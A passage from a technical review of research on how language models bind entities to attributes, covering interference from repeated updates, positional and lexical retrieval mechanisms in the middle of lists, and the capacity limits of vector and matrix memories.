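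Most errors were old values of the right key. With few updates, the models tended to give the second-to-last value. With more updates, they gave older and older values. With the most updates, they still often gave one of the first few values, but they also increasingly gave words that had never appeared in the stream.

### One answer or forty-six

More updates also make the text longer. To separate the effect of length from that of the number of updates, Wang and Sun fixed the updates at 125 or 350 per key and ran two more experiments. In one, they varied the number of keys in the text from 1 to 46. In the other, they kept the text the same length, with 46 keys, and varied how many of them the model had to report. Accuracy fell in much the same way in both. In the second experiment, Llama 4 Maverick got almost 100% right when it had to report two keys and less than 5% when it had to report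 all 46.

Wang and Sun conclude that interference limits models independently of length. Neither length nor the number of old values changed in the second experiment, so neither alone can explain the decline. When asked for two keys, the model almost always picked the newest of at least 125 values for each, from a stream of at least 5,750 pairs. It failed when asked for the newest values of many keys in a single answer. Someone who needs all 46 values from a model like this would do better to ask for a few at a time.

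Longer values also lowered accuracy. With 20 updates per key, every model scored below 40% when each value was ten words run together. Part of that drop may come from the scoring, if one wrong word makes the whole answer count as wrong.

Wang and Sun inserted an instruction near the end of the stream to forget all previous updates to a key, but it hardly helped. At 100 updates, it changed accuracy by less than 10 points, and the wrong answers then clustered around the values just before the instruction. Models that reasoned step by step did no better than their ordinary versions in three of four comparisons.

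A fake conversation worked better than an instruction to forget. The researchers inserted an exchange 120 updates before the end. In it, a user asks for the current values, an assistant gives invented ones, and the user announces a new list. With this exchange, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 updates as it normally did at 30 to 45, apparently because models disregard earlier updates more readily when they seem to belong to a finished task.

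Wang and Sun also tested whether a model's size or context window (the length of text it accepts) predicts how well it handles repeated updates. They ran a regression on 30 models, scoring each by the area under its curve, with updates on a logarithmic scale. Size was a significant predictor (p = 0.005), but the context window was not (p = 0.89). Together they explained 26% of the variation, so most of the differences between models had other causes.

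### Shuffled updates and mismatched lists

When Wang and Sun presented the updates in strict sequence rather than shuffled, accuracy no longer declined gradually. It stayed close to 100% up to a certain number of updates, then dropped abruptly to almost zero. Within a family of models, the larger ones handled more updates before their accuracy dropped.

An abrupt drop in accuracy suggests that all 46 answers depend on the same thing. In an ordered stream, the last value of every key is in a predictable place, so a model could find them all with one rule and would lose them all together if it could no longer apply that rule. In a shuffled stream, each last value is at a different distance from the end and has different old values around it. If the model starts to fail on different keys after different numbers of updates, average accuracy declines gradually, even when the failure on each key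 is sudden.

Whole texts can also fail together when the updates are shuffled. Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, ran a similar test with many freshly shuffled texts. With 200 or more updates per key, accuracy on the latest values split into two groups, above 85% in some texts and below 5% in others. Average accuracy still declines smoothly as the share of failed texts grows, so a smooth decline doesn't prove that the underlying ability fades gradually.

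Entities and their attributes can also appear in different orders, for example in "Ann, Pete and Joe each brought a dish. The soup was Joe's, the pie was Ann's and the jam was Pete's." A model that pairs the first person with the first dish will say that Ann brought the soup. The ordering IDs that Dai and colleagues found give some reason to expect this mistake. In their box lists, the third object was in the third box, so matching by order always gave the right answer.

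The bindings that Feng and Steinhardt studied mostly survived when they swapped the attributes' positions inside the model. This suggests that models could cope with mismatched order, but the model had already formed those bindings from text in matching order before the swap. A good test of whether a model forms the right bindings from mismatched text would state the same facts in both orders, keeping the length and the number of pairs fixed. If the model relies on order, its wrong answers should be the attribute whose place in the order matches the entity's.

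### First values and last values

Chattaraj and Raj mainly studied whether models recall early or recent values better. They tested 39 models on texts with 46 keys and 3 to 300 values per key, and asked for either the first or the last value of each key. They used the same texts for both questions.

Judged over the whole range of values per key, every model recalled first values better than last values. Average accuracy was 94% for both with 3 values per key, but with 300 it was 25% for first values and 3% for last values. The gap varied widely between models. On a scale that runs to about 188, OpenAI's o1 scored 186 for first values and 22 for last values, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 178 and 170. People usually show the opposite pattern in comparable tests, with new information displacing old.

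Chattaraj and Raj suggest that early values gain influence because every later token can attend to them. They offer this as an interpretation and did not examine the models' attention.

The layout of the texts may explain part of the gap. Each text opens with the first values of all 46 keys in one block, so a model can find them by position, but the last values are scattered. In a long random stream of 46 keys, a reader has to go back about 200 pairs from the end, on average, to find the last value of every key, and about three quarters of those pairs are out of date. A fairer comparison would also put the last values in one block.

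The types of error are more relevant to binding. When models failed to give the last value, 56% of the errors were another value of the same key, and 43% were failures to give any value. Only 0.7% were values of a different key, so hardly any were binding errors. But here too the keys were categories, so a value from the wrong key would have been obviously wrong. A record of several patients' blood pressure would be a harder test, because any reading could belong to any patient.

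Unlike Wang and Sun, Chattaraj and Raj found almost no invented values, and they found that model size explained only 6% of the variation in recall of last values, compared with 49% for first values. Their sample had more models that use only part of their parameters for each token, which makes total size a poorer measure. They also had to estimate the sizes of the commercial models.

### How a model replaces a binding

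Old values can come back because models don't seem to erase them. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, studied texts in which Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. Next comes an instruction to swap the contents of R and S, then a question about what is in Box R. A model could rewrite both bindings as soon as it reads the swap, or it could keep the old bindings and work out which box's original contents to retrieve when it reads the question.

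Patching in four Gemma and Llama models of 3 to 12 billion parameters supported the second possibility. Information about the sock reached the answer from where the text first mentions it, without passing through an updated Box R. Patching just before the answer also had a stronger effect than patching at the end of the swap sentence.

Oh and Demberg then found a group of attention heads that determine which position the model attends to. In a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, they copied these heads' attention weights from a text where the answer was in first place into one where it was in second place. The score of the first object in the list, the rabbit, rose by 6.8. In a control test, the score of an object that appeared only in the other text rose by 0.3. The heads therefore pass on a location rather than a word. The original link between Box R and the rabbit remains in the activations,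 and the model gives the right answer only if its attention shifts to the correct position.

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, reached a similar conclusion for texts in which objects are put into boxes, removed and moved around. They trained probes on the last token before the answer in CodeLlama-13B. The probes predicted with nearly 90% accuracy whether an object was in the box in question (chance was about 50%). Probes that predicted which box each mentioned object was in stayed below 30% accuracy. The model seems to gather the information it needs about one box when it reaches the question, rather than keep a running record of all the boxes.

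The models handle removal especially crudely, marking an object as removed without using the information about which box it left. This works as long as each object exists in only one box and the instructions make sense. Tang and colleagues tested texts where, for example, the hat is in Box 3, an instruction says to remove the hat from Box 0, and the question asks what Box 3 contains. The instruction should have no effect, but CodeLlama-13B left out the object in 84% of cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 49%. When the researchers erased the mark from the activations, the models included the object in 66% and 59% of the failed cases, respectively.

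The larger model was much better at a related task. When a text removed an object and then put it in another box, CodeLlama-13B wrongly left it out in 62% of cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 1%. All these texts had only seven boxes, so a heavy load can't explain the failures. A model may be able to hold many fixed bindings and still make mistakes when one changes.

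## Why are facts in the middle of a list confused with their neighbours?

A model that finds a fact by its place in a list has to tell that place from the ones beside it. Models do this well at the two ends of a list but poorly in the middle, where they often locate the fact only roughly. This is the main finding of Gur-Arieh and colleagues (ICLR 2026).

The study covered nine open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. Each text listed K groups of two or three entities, such as "John performed rock music on the piano", and the model then had to name one member of a group. K ranged from 3 to 20. The ten tasks had settings that included boxes, sports events and Python dictionaries. Two models did all ten tasks, and the other seven did two each.

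### One patch, three answers

A correct answer doesn't show how the model found it. If the question is what Tim loves, the model could look up the fourth item in the list, the item that goes with the name Tim, or the item that a stored pointer leads to, and all three would give the same word. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore built pairs of texts in which the three routes lead to different words:

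| Place in the list | Original text | Counterfactual text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Correct answer | tea | pie |

The researchers ran the model on the counterfactual text and copied the residual stream at the final token, from a layer where the model had computed what to look for but had not yet retrieved the word. They then put this activation into the run on the original text and let that run finish.

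The answer depends on what the copied activation contains. Under the positional mechanism, it contains Ann's place in the counterfactual text, which is second, so the model should answer "jam", the second item in the original text. Under the lexical mechanism, it contains the name from the question, Ann, so the model should answer "ale", which is what Ann loves in the original text. Under the reflexive mechanism, it contains a pointer to the counterfactual answer, pie, so the model should find pie in the original text, where it belongs to Pete, and answer "pie". If the patch has no effect, the answer is still "tea".

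The model might also have answered "pie" because the copied activation already contained the word itself. To test this, the researchers used counterfactual texts whose answer, such as "cod", didn't appear in the original text. The model could give that answer if the patch carried the word, but not if it carried a pointer, because the original text had no "cod" to retrieve. The model did not answer "cod" when the patch was applied at the usual layer, but it did when the patch was applied one layer later. The first result shows that the usual patch carries a pointer, and the second shows that the model can answer with a word missing from the text.

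### Why reading leftwards calls for a pointer

The reflexive mechanism makes sense because a token can attend only to earlier tokens. It still seems roundabout, since the model can't use a pointer to the answer until it has found where the answer is.

In "Tim loves tea", the token "tea" can attend back to "Tim", so the model can store the name at "tea" as an address. When asked "What does Tim love?", the model matches the name in the question to that address and retrieves "tea" directly.

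The question "Who loves tea?" is harder. The answer is now "Tim", which comes before "tea", so the word in the question has no matching address there. According to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, the model gets around this in three steps:

1. As it reads the list, it copies a pointer to "Tim" forward to "tea".
2. When "tea" appears in the question, that token attends to the earlier "tea" and picks up the pointer.
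3. The pointer moves to the final token, where it leads the model back to "Tim".

The researchers tested this route by blocking attention between chosen tokens. For questions whose answer comes first in its group, they stopped the word in the question from attending to the same word in the list and to the token just after it. They did this in layers 8 to 12, and accuracy fell to 6%. For a question that the lexical mechanism can answer, they stopped the word in the question from attending to any entity in the list, in every layer, and accuracy was still 90%. The account predicts this difference because the lexical mechanism needs only the word in the question, while the reflexive mechanism has to fetch a pointer from the list.

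The extra step might make backward questions harder. *Long-context Language Models Fail in Basic Retrieval Tasks Without Sufficient Reasoning Steps* (2024) reports that some models could find the value for a given key in a long text but did very badly when asked to find the key for a given value. However, the paper suggests that this happened because the models treated the backward question as a comparison of numbers rather than a lookup.

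### Sharp at the ends, blurred in the middle

With 20 groups in the text, the positional mechanism almost fully controlled the answer when the patch pointed to the first or last group, but it accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle of the list. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms accounted for many of the others. The reflexive mechanism dominated when the answer was the first of the three entities in its group, the lexical mechanism dominated when it was the last, and both contributed when it was the second.

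Many of the remaining answers matched none of the three predictions but clustered around the group that the patch pointed to. If the patch pointed to the tenth group, for example, the model was more likely to give an item from the ninth or eleventh group than one from the third. The positional mechanism therefore still affected answers in the middle of the list, but imprecisely. The 20% figure understates its influence because it counts only exact matches.

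The same pattern appeared in all nine models and all ten tasks, and it persisted when the wording varied from group to group. It became stronger as the list grew. With three groups, position worked well even for the middle one, as in earlier studies of short lists. As K rose to 20, position had less and less effect on the models' answers about the middle groups.

One reason may be that the model represents the middle positions too similarly to tell them apart. Gur-Arieh and colleagues trained linear probes to read a group's position from the model's activations, using lists of 5, 10, 15 and 20 groups. The first and last groups were easy to identify, but the activations for the middle groups overlapped, and the overlap grew as the lists got longer.

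Other probe results are harder to fit into this account. Enouen and Galhotra trained probes on the small models from their test of similar keys, using the activations at the answer words in a list of 20. In the model that encodes position in every layer, the probe identified the right place 95% of the time. Even if all the errors were in the middle, the probe must have identified most middle places correctly. The confusion might therefore arise later, when the model uses the place to answer a question. But this was a different and much smaller model, and a probe can pick up distinctions that the model doesn't use.

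### Newer designs rely less on position

All nine models in the original experiments encode position in every layer. Many newer models treat position differently from layer to layer, and some don't encode it in certain layers. Enouen and Galhotra repeated the patching experiment on 13 models of the older design and 9 of the newer, with 20 groups in each text. The positional mechanism had the largest share of the three in every older model, while either the lexical or the reflexive mechanism had the largest share in every newer one, including the Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 models.

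Position's share of the answers that matched one of the three mechanisms ranged from 22% in the smallest Gemma 4 model to 65% in Qwen2.5-72B. These percentages leave out answers that matched none of the mechanisms, which made up more than a quarter of all answers in many models, and patches that had no effect, which made up 40% of the patches in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model.

The small models, which differ only in design, suggest a reason for the shift. In the one that encodes position only in its short-range layers, the accuracy of the probe for a word's place fell from 95% to 83%, while that of the probe for the word paired with each answer stayed at 99%. This may be why that model relies more on words and is more easily confused by similar keys. Newer models may therefore be less prone to position confusion.

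### A bell curve and two spikes

Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarised their findings in a formula that predicts how likely the model is to choose each item. Let p, l and r be the places that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. Item i gets the score

score(i) = w_pos × N(i; p, σ) + w_lex × [i = l] + w_ref × [i = r]

Here N(i; p, σ) is the height at i of a bell curve (a normal distribution) with centre p and width σ. Each square bracket equals 1 when the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. The positional mechanism therefore raises the scores of all the items near p, while each of the other two raises the score of a single item. The probability of choosing item i is proportional to exp(score(i)), the same rule that turns attention scores into attention weights.

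The width depends on where in the list the curve is centred:

σ = α(p/K)² + β(p/K) + γ

The researchers fitted α, β, γ and w_pos to the data, along with a separate w_lex and w_ref for each position in the list. The fitted curve was narrow at the start of the list, wider in the middle and narrower again towards the end.

They patched the smallest Gemma model 150 times for each of the 8,000 combinations of p, l and r in a list of 20, and averaged its probabilities for each one. They fitted the formula to 70% of the combinations and tested it on half of the rest. The scores below measure how similar the predicted probabilities are to the model's, from 0 to 1 (one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence). The columns show where the answer came in its group of three.

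| Version of the formula | Answer first | Answer second | Answer third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| No lexical spike | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| No reflexive spike | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Bell curve only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Position only, always exact | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Same probability for every item | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The full formula scored 0.95 on average. The older view, that the model always retrieves the item at exactly the right place, scored 0.44, which is worse than the 0.50 scored by assuming all 20 items are equally likely. A prediction that puts all its probability on one item scores badly whenever the model chooses another.

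Comparing 0.95 with 0.44 overstates the importance of the lexical and reflexive mechanisms, because the older view also treats position as always exact. The bell curve alone averages 0.76, so more than half of the improvement comes from allowing position to be imprecise. The rest comes from the two spikes.

The formula also simplifies how the mechanisms interact by adding the three terms together. In the real model, when the lexical signal pointed close to the place that the positional signal indicated, the lexical signal grew stronger and the positional signal weaker. When the lexical and reflexive signals pointed to nearby places, the reflexive signal suppressed the lexical one. The formula fits well even though it leaves out these interactions.

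A toy case shows how much the width matters. The numbers here are invented, not fitted to any model. Take a list of 20 items where the right one is tenth, the positional weight is 10, and there is no reflexive spike:

| Width of the curve | Lexical spike | Probability of the right item | Probability of each item next to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | 0.99 | 0.001 |
| 3 | none | 0.10 | 0.095 |
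| 3 | 5 | 0.94 | 0.006 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.46 | 0.058 |

Position is enough to find the right item when the curve is narrow, but when the curve is wide, the right item is barely more likely than its neighbours, the ninth and the eleventh. This is partly because the wide curve is also lower. Its peak adds 1.3 to the score instead of 8.0, so even distant items keep some probability. If the wide curve also peaked at 8.0, the right item would have a probability of 0.35, and nearly all the errors would be confusions with close neighbours.

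A lexical spike of 5 almost makes up for the blur, because it favours the tenth item and none of its neighbours. With a spike of 2, more than half of the answers are wrong. On this account, a model can represent positions in the middle of a list very imprecisely and still answer well, as long as the word in the question clearly points to one item.

### More entities or more text?

The blur seems to come from the number of groups rather than the length of the text. Length could also have explained it, as with the fall in recall, because lists with more groups are longer. To separate the two, Gur-Arieh and colleagues added filler to lists of 3 to 19 groups until each text was as long as a list of 20. The padding only slightly changed the share of answers each mechanism accounted for.

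The number of groups therefore matters more than length, at least over the range tested, which was only 20 short clauses, or a few hundred tokens at most. The control also measured what determines the answer after a patch, not how often the unpatched model is right, so it doesn't conflict with the evidence that length alone can reduce accuracy.

In another experiment, the researchers kept the number of groups at 20 but made the text much longer by inserting filler between the groups, with phrases like "this is a known fact". They added up to 500 tokens of filler between one group and the next, or about 10,000 tokens in total. They report this test for the smallest Gemma model on the boxes task.

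The pattern was stable at first, even when filler made the text ten times as long as the original list. With more filler, the lexical mechanism accounted for fewer answers, while the positional mechanism and the unexplained answers around it accounted for slightly more. The bell curve also widened. At 10,000 tokens, the model had almost no usable information about position in the first half of the list, apart from the first group, though position in the second half remained clearer.

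The model's design may have contributed to this result. Enouen and Galhotra note that half of the attention layers in Gemma 2 models attend only to the nearest 4,096 tokens. With 500 tokens between groups, only about the last eight groups are within that distance of the question. The text was also longer than the 8,192 tokens that Gemma 2 models are designed to handle. A model that can attend over longer distances might keep the early places apart for longer.

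### Is this why models get "lost in the middle"?

Models often use information at the start or end of a long text better than information in the middle. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) named this effect in *Lost in the Middle*. GPT-3.5's accuracy dropped by more than 20 percentage points when the document with the answer was in the middle of the text. One of their tests was a binding task, in which the model received a list of random keys and values and had to return the value for one key. They made the text longer by adding pairs, so the number of pairs the model had to keep apart increased along with the length.

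Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that their findings might explain the effect, because the lexical signal weakens in a long text and the positional signal is too blurred to replace it. The toy case shows how this could happen. When position is blurred, reducing the lexical spike from 5 to 2 roughly halves the chance of a right answer. The same reduction would do little harm at the ends of a list, where position is sharp.

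This explanation works best for short lists, where the blur is in the middle. It fits the 10,000-token test less well, where the blur covered almost the whole first half of the list. If accuracy followed the same pattern, the model would do worst on early facts rather than middle ones. The test didn't measure this, because it tracked the effects of patches rather than the unpatched model's errors.

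Other studies of long texts found a similar pattern. *HELMET* (2024), a set of tests with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, found that models generally did best with the most recent information and often recalled the middle better than the start. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) found that the dip in the middle was clearest when the text filled up to half of the model's context window. In longer texts, the start's advantage shrank, the end's grew, and the dip disappeared. The result of the filler test is therefore closer to what happens in very long texts than to the original effect.

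Some rival explanations don't involve binding. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) derives the U-shape mathematically for untrained models. Every later token can attend to the first tokens, so the first tokens' influence builds up from layer to layer. The last token has a direct path to the output through the residual stream. Tokens in the middle have neither advantage. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) also traces the pattern to the architecture, but its account includes how the model encodes position.

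Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), whose paper is also called *Lost in the Middle*, attribute the effect to the tasks models are trained on. In their experiments, models trained on tasks that required information from far back did better with the start of the text, models trained on tasks that mostly required recent information did better with the end, and models trained on both showed the U-shape.

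These accounts can all be partly right, because the architectural theories concern how much each token influences the output, while the bell curve concerns which item the model picks. Weak influence from the middle of a text might even be one reason why the model represents middle positions poorly. But the accounts lead us to expect different errors. If the model confuses positions, wrong answers should come from items near the right one, whereas if middle tokens only have little influence, there is no particular reason for neighbours to be more common than other items.

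The effect is now small in the usual document test. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 20 documents, one of which contained the answer, and moved that document to five places in the list. In English, the gap between the best and worst places was 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. Most models still did slightly better when the document was at the ends of the list. Position made less difference to the two DeepSeek models tested when step-by-step reasoning was switched on.

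This test is easier than a list of bindings, though. A question about one topic shares many words with the document that answers it and few with the other 19, so the model can find the document with little information about its position. In a list of 20 people and their drinks, the items differ only in the person and the drink. Small differences in accuracy between document positions therefore don't show that models can keep apart the facts in the middle of such a list.

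### From patched answers to ordinary errors

In an unpatched run on ordinary text, the item's position, the word in the question (the lexical mechanism) and the pointer (the reflexive mechanism) normally all lead to the same item. Patching makes them conflict. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also ran patches in which position and one of the other two mechanisms, depending on the type of question, pointed to the same item. The model then consistently chose that item.

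The 20% figure for the middle of the list therefore describes which signal the model follows when the signals point to different answers. It doesn't mean that the model gets the other 80% of questions about the middle wrong. In the attention-blocking experiments, accuracy was 98% before the researchers blocked anything.

The toy case shows both situations with the width kept at 3 and the lexical spike at 5. When both signals point to the tenth item, the model chooses it 94% of the time. If a patch makes the lexical signal point to the sixteenth item while position still points to the tenth, the model chooses the sixteenth 83% of the time and the tenth only 2%. Someone who saw only the patched result might conclude that position hardly matters, and the blur in the position signal might go unnoticed in the unpatched result.

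Blurred position can cause an ordinary error only if the sharper signals are also weak or misleading, as they can be when names are alike. Gur-Arieh and colleagues created an extreme case by making the lexical or reflexive signal point to something that wasn't in the text. The model then relied on position, and its answers scattered around the position the patch indicated.

If the same thing happens in unpatched runs, wrong answers should tend to come from nearby items. In the toy case with a width of 3, 21% of wrong answers come from items next to the correct one, compared with 11% if errors were spread evenly over the other 19 items. A lexical spike on the correct item makes errors rarer but doesn't change these proportions, so neighbours should still account for a disproportionate share of the errors in a model that seldom fails.

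The available evidence on ordinary errors doesn't show that facts are confused with their neighbours. Ravulapalli and Chadha found that wrong answers came from neighbouring items no more often than expected by chance. A wrong answer also needn't mean that the model lost the information about the right item. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) could often recover the correct binding from the activations with a probe.

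The first of these results counts seriously against position confusion as a general explanation, but the conditions were different. Ravulapalli and Chadha put 256 tokens of filler between the list and the question, and their models did best on early items rather than on items at both ends. A more direct test would take the errors models make without patching on the lists that Gur-Arieh and colleagues used, and measure how far each wrong answer was from the right one.

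## Do binding vectors interfere with one another?

The effect of crosstalk depends on how many bindings share a vector and how many dimensions the vector has. A short calculation shows when the noise is large enough to cause errors.

### The noise in a sum of bindings

Suppose a model stored all K pairs of a text in a single vector of d numbers. In one simple scheme, every entity has a random list of d entries, each +1 or −1. Every attribute has a random list whose entries are +1/√d or −1/√d, which gives it a length of 1. To bind Ann to pie, the model multiplies the two lists entry by entry. To store several pairs, it adds up the products:

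memory = Ann × pie + Pete × jam + Joe × ale + …

To find out what Ann loves, the model multiplies the memory by Ann's list again. Every entry of Ann × Ann is 1, so the result is

Ann × memory = pie + (Ann × Pete × jam) + (Ann × Joe × ale) + …

The result is the original vector for pie plus K − 1 leftover terms. These terms are the crosstalk, and each one looks like a random vector of length 1.

The model then takes the dot product of this result with every candidate answer. Pie's dot product with itself is 1. The dot product of one leftover term with any candidate is a sum of d numbers, each +1/d or −1/d at random, so its variance is d × 1/d² = 1/d. With K − 1 such terms, the noise on a candidate has a standard deviation of √((K − 1)/d).

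The model makes an error when noise lifts a wrong candidate above the right one. The chance that normally distributed noise exceeds t standard deviations falls roughly as exp(−t²/2). With M candidates, the largest noise is therefore typically about √(2 ln M) standard deviations. Errors set in when this reaches the right answer's score of 1. For large K, where K − 1 is close to K, that gives

√(2 ln M) × √(K/d) = 1, or K = d / (2 ln M)

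Ravulapalli and Chadha scored 25 possible answers, so 2 ln M is about 6.4. A vector of 4,096 numbers, a common width for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, would hold about 640 pairs before errors begin, and a vector of 30 numbers would hold about 5.

Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2018), in *A theory of sequence indexing and working memory in recurrent neural networks*, derived the full accuracy curve for memories of this kind. For large K, it depends only on d/K and the number of candidates, whatever distribution the random vectors come from, and it closely matched their simulations. With 25 candidates, it gives these loads:

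| Right answers | Pairs at d = 4,096 | Pairs at d = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | about 180 | about 1 |
| 70% | about 640 | about 5 |
| 50% | about 1,090 | about 8 |

The simple estimate therefore marks the load at which about 30% of answers are wrong.

Capacity grows in proportion to the vectors' dimension. Mirus, Stewart and Conradt (2020), in *Analyzing the Capacity of Distributed Vector Representations to Encode Spatial Information*, added random vectors together and checked whether the sum was clearly more similar to its members than to other vectors. By their strict criterion, it was for sums of up to about 25, 50 and 100 vectors at 256, 512 and 1,024 dimensions. These results are close to the theoretical limits. A member's cosine similarity to a sum of K vectors is about 1/√K, and the criterion required a similarity of 3/√d in d dimensions, so the limit should be d/9, or 28, 57 and 114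 vectors.

The number of candidates matters much less, because the formula uses only its logarithm. Going from 25 candidates to 25,000 cuts the capacity to about a third. *A comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (2020) reports the same relationship from earlier work on one of these schemes, where the number of candidates can grow exponentially with the dimension without lowering accuracy.

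### Full width or a small subspace?

Random interference between bindings across the full width of the residual stream is far too weak to explain the measured limits. If Pythia-410M added up random bindings in one of its 1,024-number vectors, it would still get half its answers right with about 270 pairs. In the broad test, the model's recall fell below half at three pairs.

Crowding in a small subspace could explain such limits. Ravulapalli and Chadha's data include an estimate of how many directions the models' entity vectors use. This estimate, the participation ratio, is 10 if the vectors vary equally along ten directions and lower if a few of those directions dominate. Its median was 25 for older models and 33 for newer ones. If the pairs were summed in 30 dimensions, half the answers would be wrong at about eight pairs, which is within the measured range of 3 to 24.

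This is only an order-of-magnitude argument. It assumes that the vectors are random, that the model has no other way to find the answer, and that it adds all the bindings together in one vector, which a transformer doesn't do.

### A separate vector for every token

A transformer avoids most of the noise that comes from adding pairs together, even in a small subspace, because attention compares the question's query with each token's key separately. Suppose the keys are random vectors of length 1 in 30 dimensions, and the query matches the right key exactly, so that key scores 1. Each wrong key gets a random score with a standard deviation of 1/√30, or about 0.18. More pairs give more chances of a high score by accident, but they don't make each score noisier. With 20 pairs, the highest wrong score is typically about 0.34. If the model instead added the 20 pairs together, the highest wrong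 score among 25 candidates would be about 1.6, well above the right answer's average of 1.

Memories that compare a query with each stored item can therefore hold far more than memories that add the items together. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (Barnfield, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites proofs that the capacity of some such memories grows exponentially with the dimension. So a 30-dimensional subspace would limit a transformer to eight pairs only if the transformer's keys were much more alike than random vectors, or its attention were too weakly focused on the best match.

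### Models that do share storage

Language models built on linear attention or state-space layers replace the growing collection of token vectors with a fixed-size state, which they update at every token. All their bindings share the numbers in that state, so crosstalk is a constraint on these models.

The state is often a matrix, which has room for more pairs than a vector of the same width. Barnfield and colleagues proved how many random pairs a d × d matrix can hold if every key must retrieve its own value ahead of all the others. The reasoning resembles the calculation for a sum, with d² numbers in place of d. The noise on each competing value has a standard deviation of about √K/d, and the largest of K competitors is about √(2 ln K) times that. It reaches the right value's score when

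d² = 2K ln K

Some matrix retrieves every pair if d² is clearly above this threshold, and no matrix can if d² is clearly below it. The proof is for very large matrices, but as a rough guide, a 128 × 128 matrix could hold about 1,160 pairs. For a simplified version of the problem, *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) also derives a sharp limit in terms of K ln K / d² and reports good agreement with simulations.

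Barnfield and colleagues showed that somewhat beyond the limit, the right value for a pair can still rank above most of its competitors, even though it no longer always ranks first, so a later step might be able to pick it out.

Random keys are a favourable case. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometry-Based Capacity Theory for Finite-Feature Associative Memory*, split the crosstalk in a fixed-size memory into two parts:

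crosstalk ≈ (K − 1)/R + the sum of squared overlaps between the target's key and the other keys

Here R is the number of features the memory uses to represent each key. A larger R shrinks the first part but leaves the second unchanged. With 20 pairs, 4,000 features and no overlap between keys, the crosstalk is about 0.005. If the target's key has an overlap of 0.3 with each of the other 19, the second part adds 19 × 0.3², or about 1.7.

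The researchers tested this on medical scans by comparing a memory holding one image from each of 120 patients with a memory holding five neighbouring images from each of 24 patients. Both held 120 items, but the second had a lower limit on retrieval quality in all eight combinations of body part, scan type and image encoder. Similar items therefore interfere more in a shared memory. The result doesn't carry over directly to transformers, which keep the items separate.

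Falling recall doesn't prove that storage has run out, even in a fixed-size memory. In *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, Boesch and Wee (2026) trained small networks whose state held 1,024 numbers. A 32 × 32 matrix, which holds the same number, has room for roughly 110 random pairs by Barnfield and colleagues' threshold. One design recalled 100% of values with 8 pairs and 97% with 16, but only 52% with 32. Adding a short convolution, which mixes each token with the three before it without enlarging the state, raised recall with 32 pairs to 98%. A better learning rate alone raised it to 87%.

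Another of their tests had only four pairs, followed by a stretch of distracting tokens. All the fixed-state networks scored at chance, while a small attention network got every answer right. Boesch and Wee attribute this to the distractors overwriting the bindings, which can't happen when each token keeps its own entry. When they varied the distance between the pairs and the question during training, one fixed-state design learned the task in 7 of 10 runs, several of them perfectly. This means the design had enough storage for the bindings, but had not learned to protect them from the distractors in the original training.

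### Two entities on one token

A transformer can also store information about more than one entity on the same token. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave Qwen3-32B 10,000 texts that each described eight characters. Four sentences about each character implied one of 15 traits, such as patience or bravery. Probes trained on the model's activations at the full stops identified the current character's trait almost perfectly and the previous character's trait well. They were much worse at identifying the traits of earlier characters, except for the first.

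The model represents "the current character is brave" and "the previous character is brave" along largely separate directions, which Bogdan and Lindsey call the current-entity slot and the prior-entity slot. The probe weights for the two slots had a correlation of only 0.11. One token can therefore hold a trait for each character with little interference.

Only the current-entity slot seems to matter for factual questions. In "Alice is tall. Bob is cool.", the tokens about Bob also encode that the previous character is tall. Bogdan and Lindsey asked the model whether anyone in a list was tall, or what the tall character was called. Patching Alice's tokens changed the answer, but patching Bob's had almost no effect. The prior-entity slot influenced answers about neighbours, such as who came after Alice or whether two adjacent characters had opposite traits. This division may help prevent binding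 errors, since a model that used both slots in the same way could attribute Alice's height to Bob.

Bogdan and Lindsey then tried sentences that push two bindings onto one token, such as "Ann bakes and Pete eats pies. Pete bakes and Ann eats cakes." The model can't link Ann's baking or Pete's eating to pies until it reaches "pies", so both links must form there or later. The researchers tested whether models could complete statements such as "Ann is the one who bakes…" without reasoning first.

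Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance. Much larger open models, including Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, also made frequent mistakes. The best models tested, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, mostly answered correctly. A model can score 75% by storing only one of the two links at each object and guessing the other, so a score up to that level is weak evidence of success.

The difficulty came from the sentence structure, not the number of facts. Most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence. They also did much better with sentences like "Pies are baked by Ann and eaten by Pete", where the model can store each link at a different name.

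Random crosstalk can't explain these failures, because the noise in a sum of two random 4,096-dimensional bindings has a standard deviation of only about 0.016, compared with a signal of 1. The models must have had trouble writing two usable bindings to one token or reading them back. How the best models avoided the problem is unknown. They might store both bindings on the object's token, or put one of them on the next token, such as the full stop. A model that can reason in writing can also avoid the problem by restating the sentence as two simpler ones.

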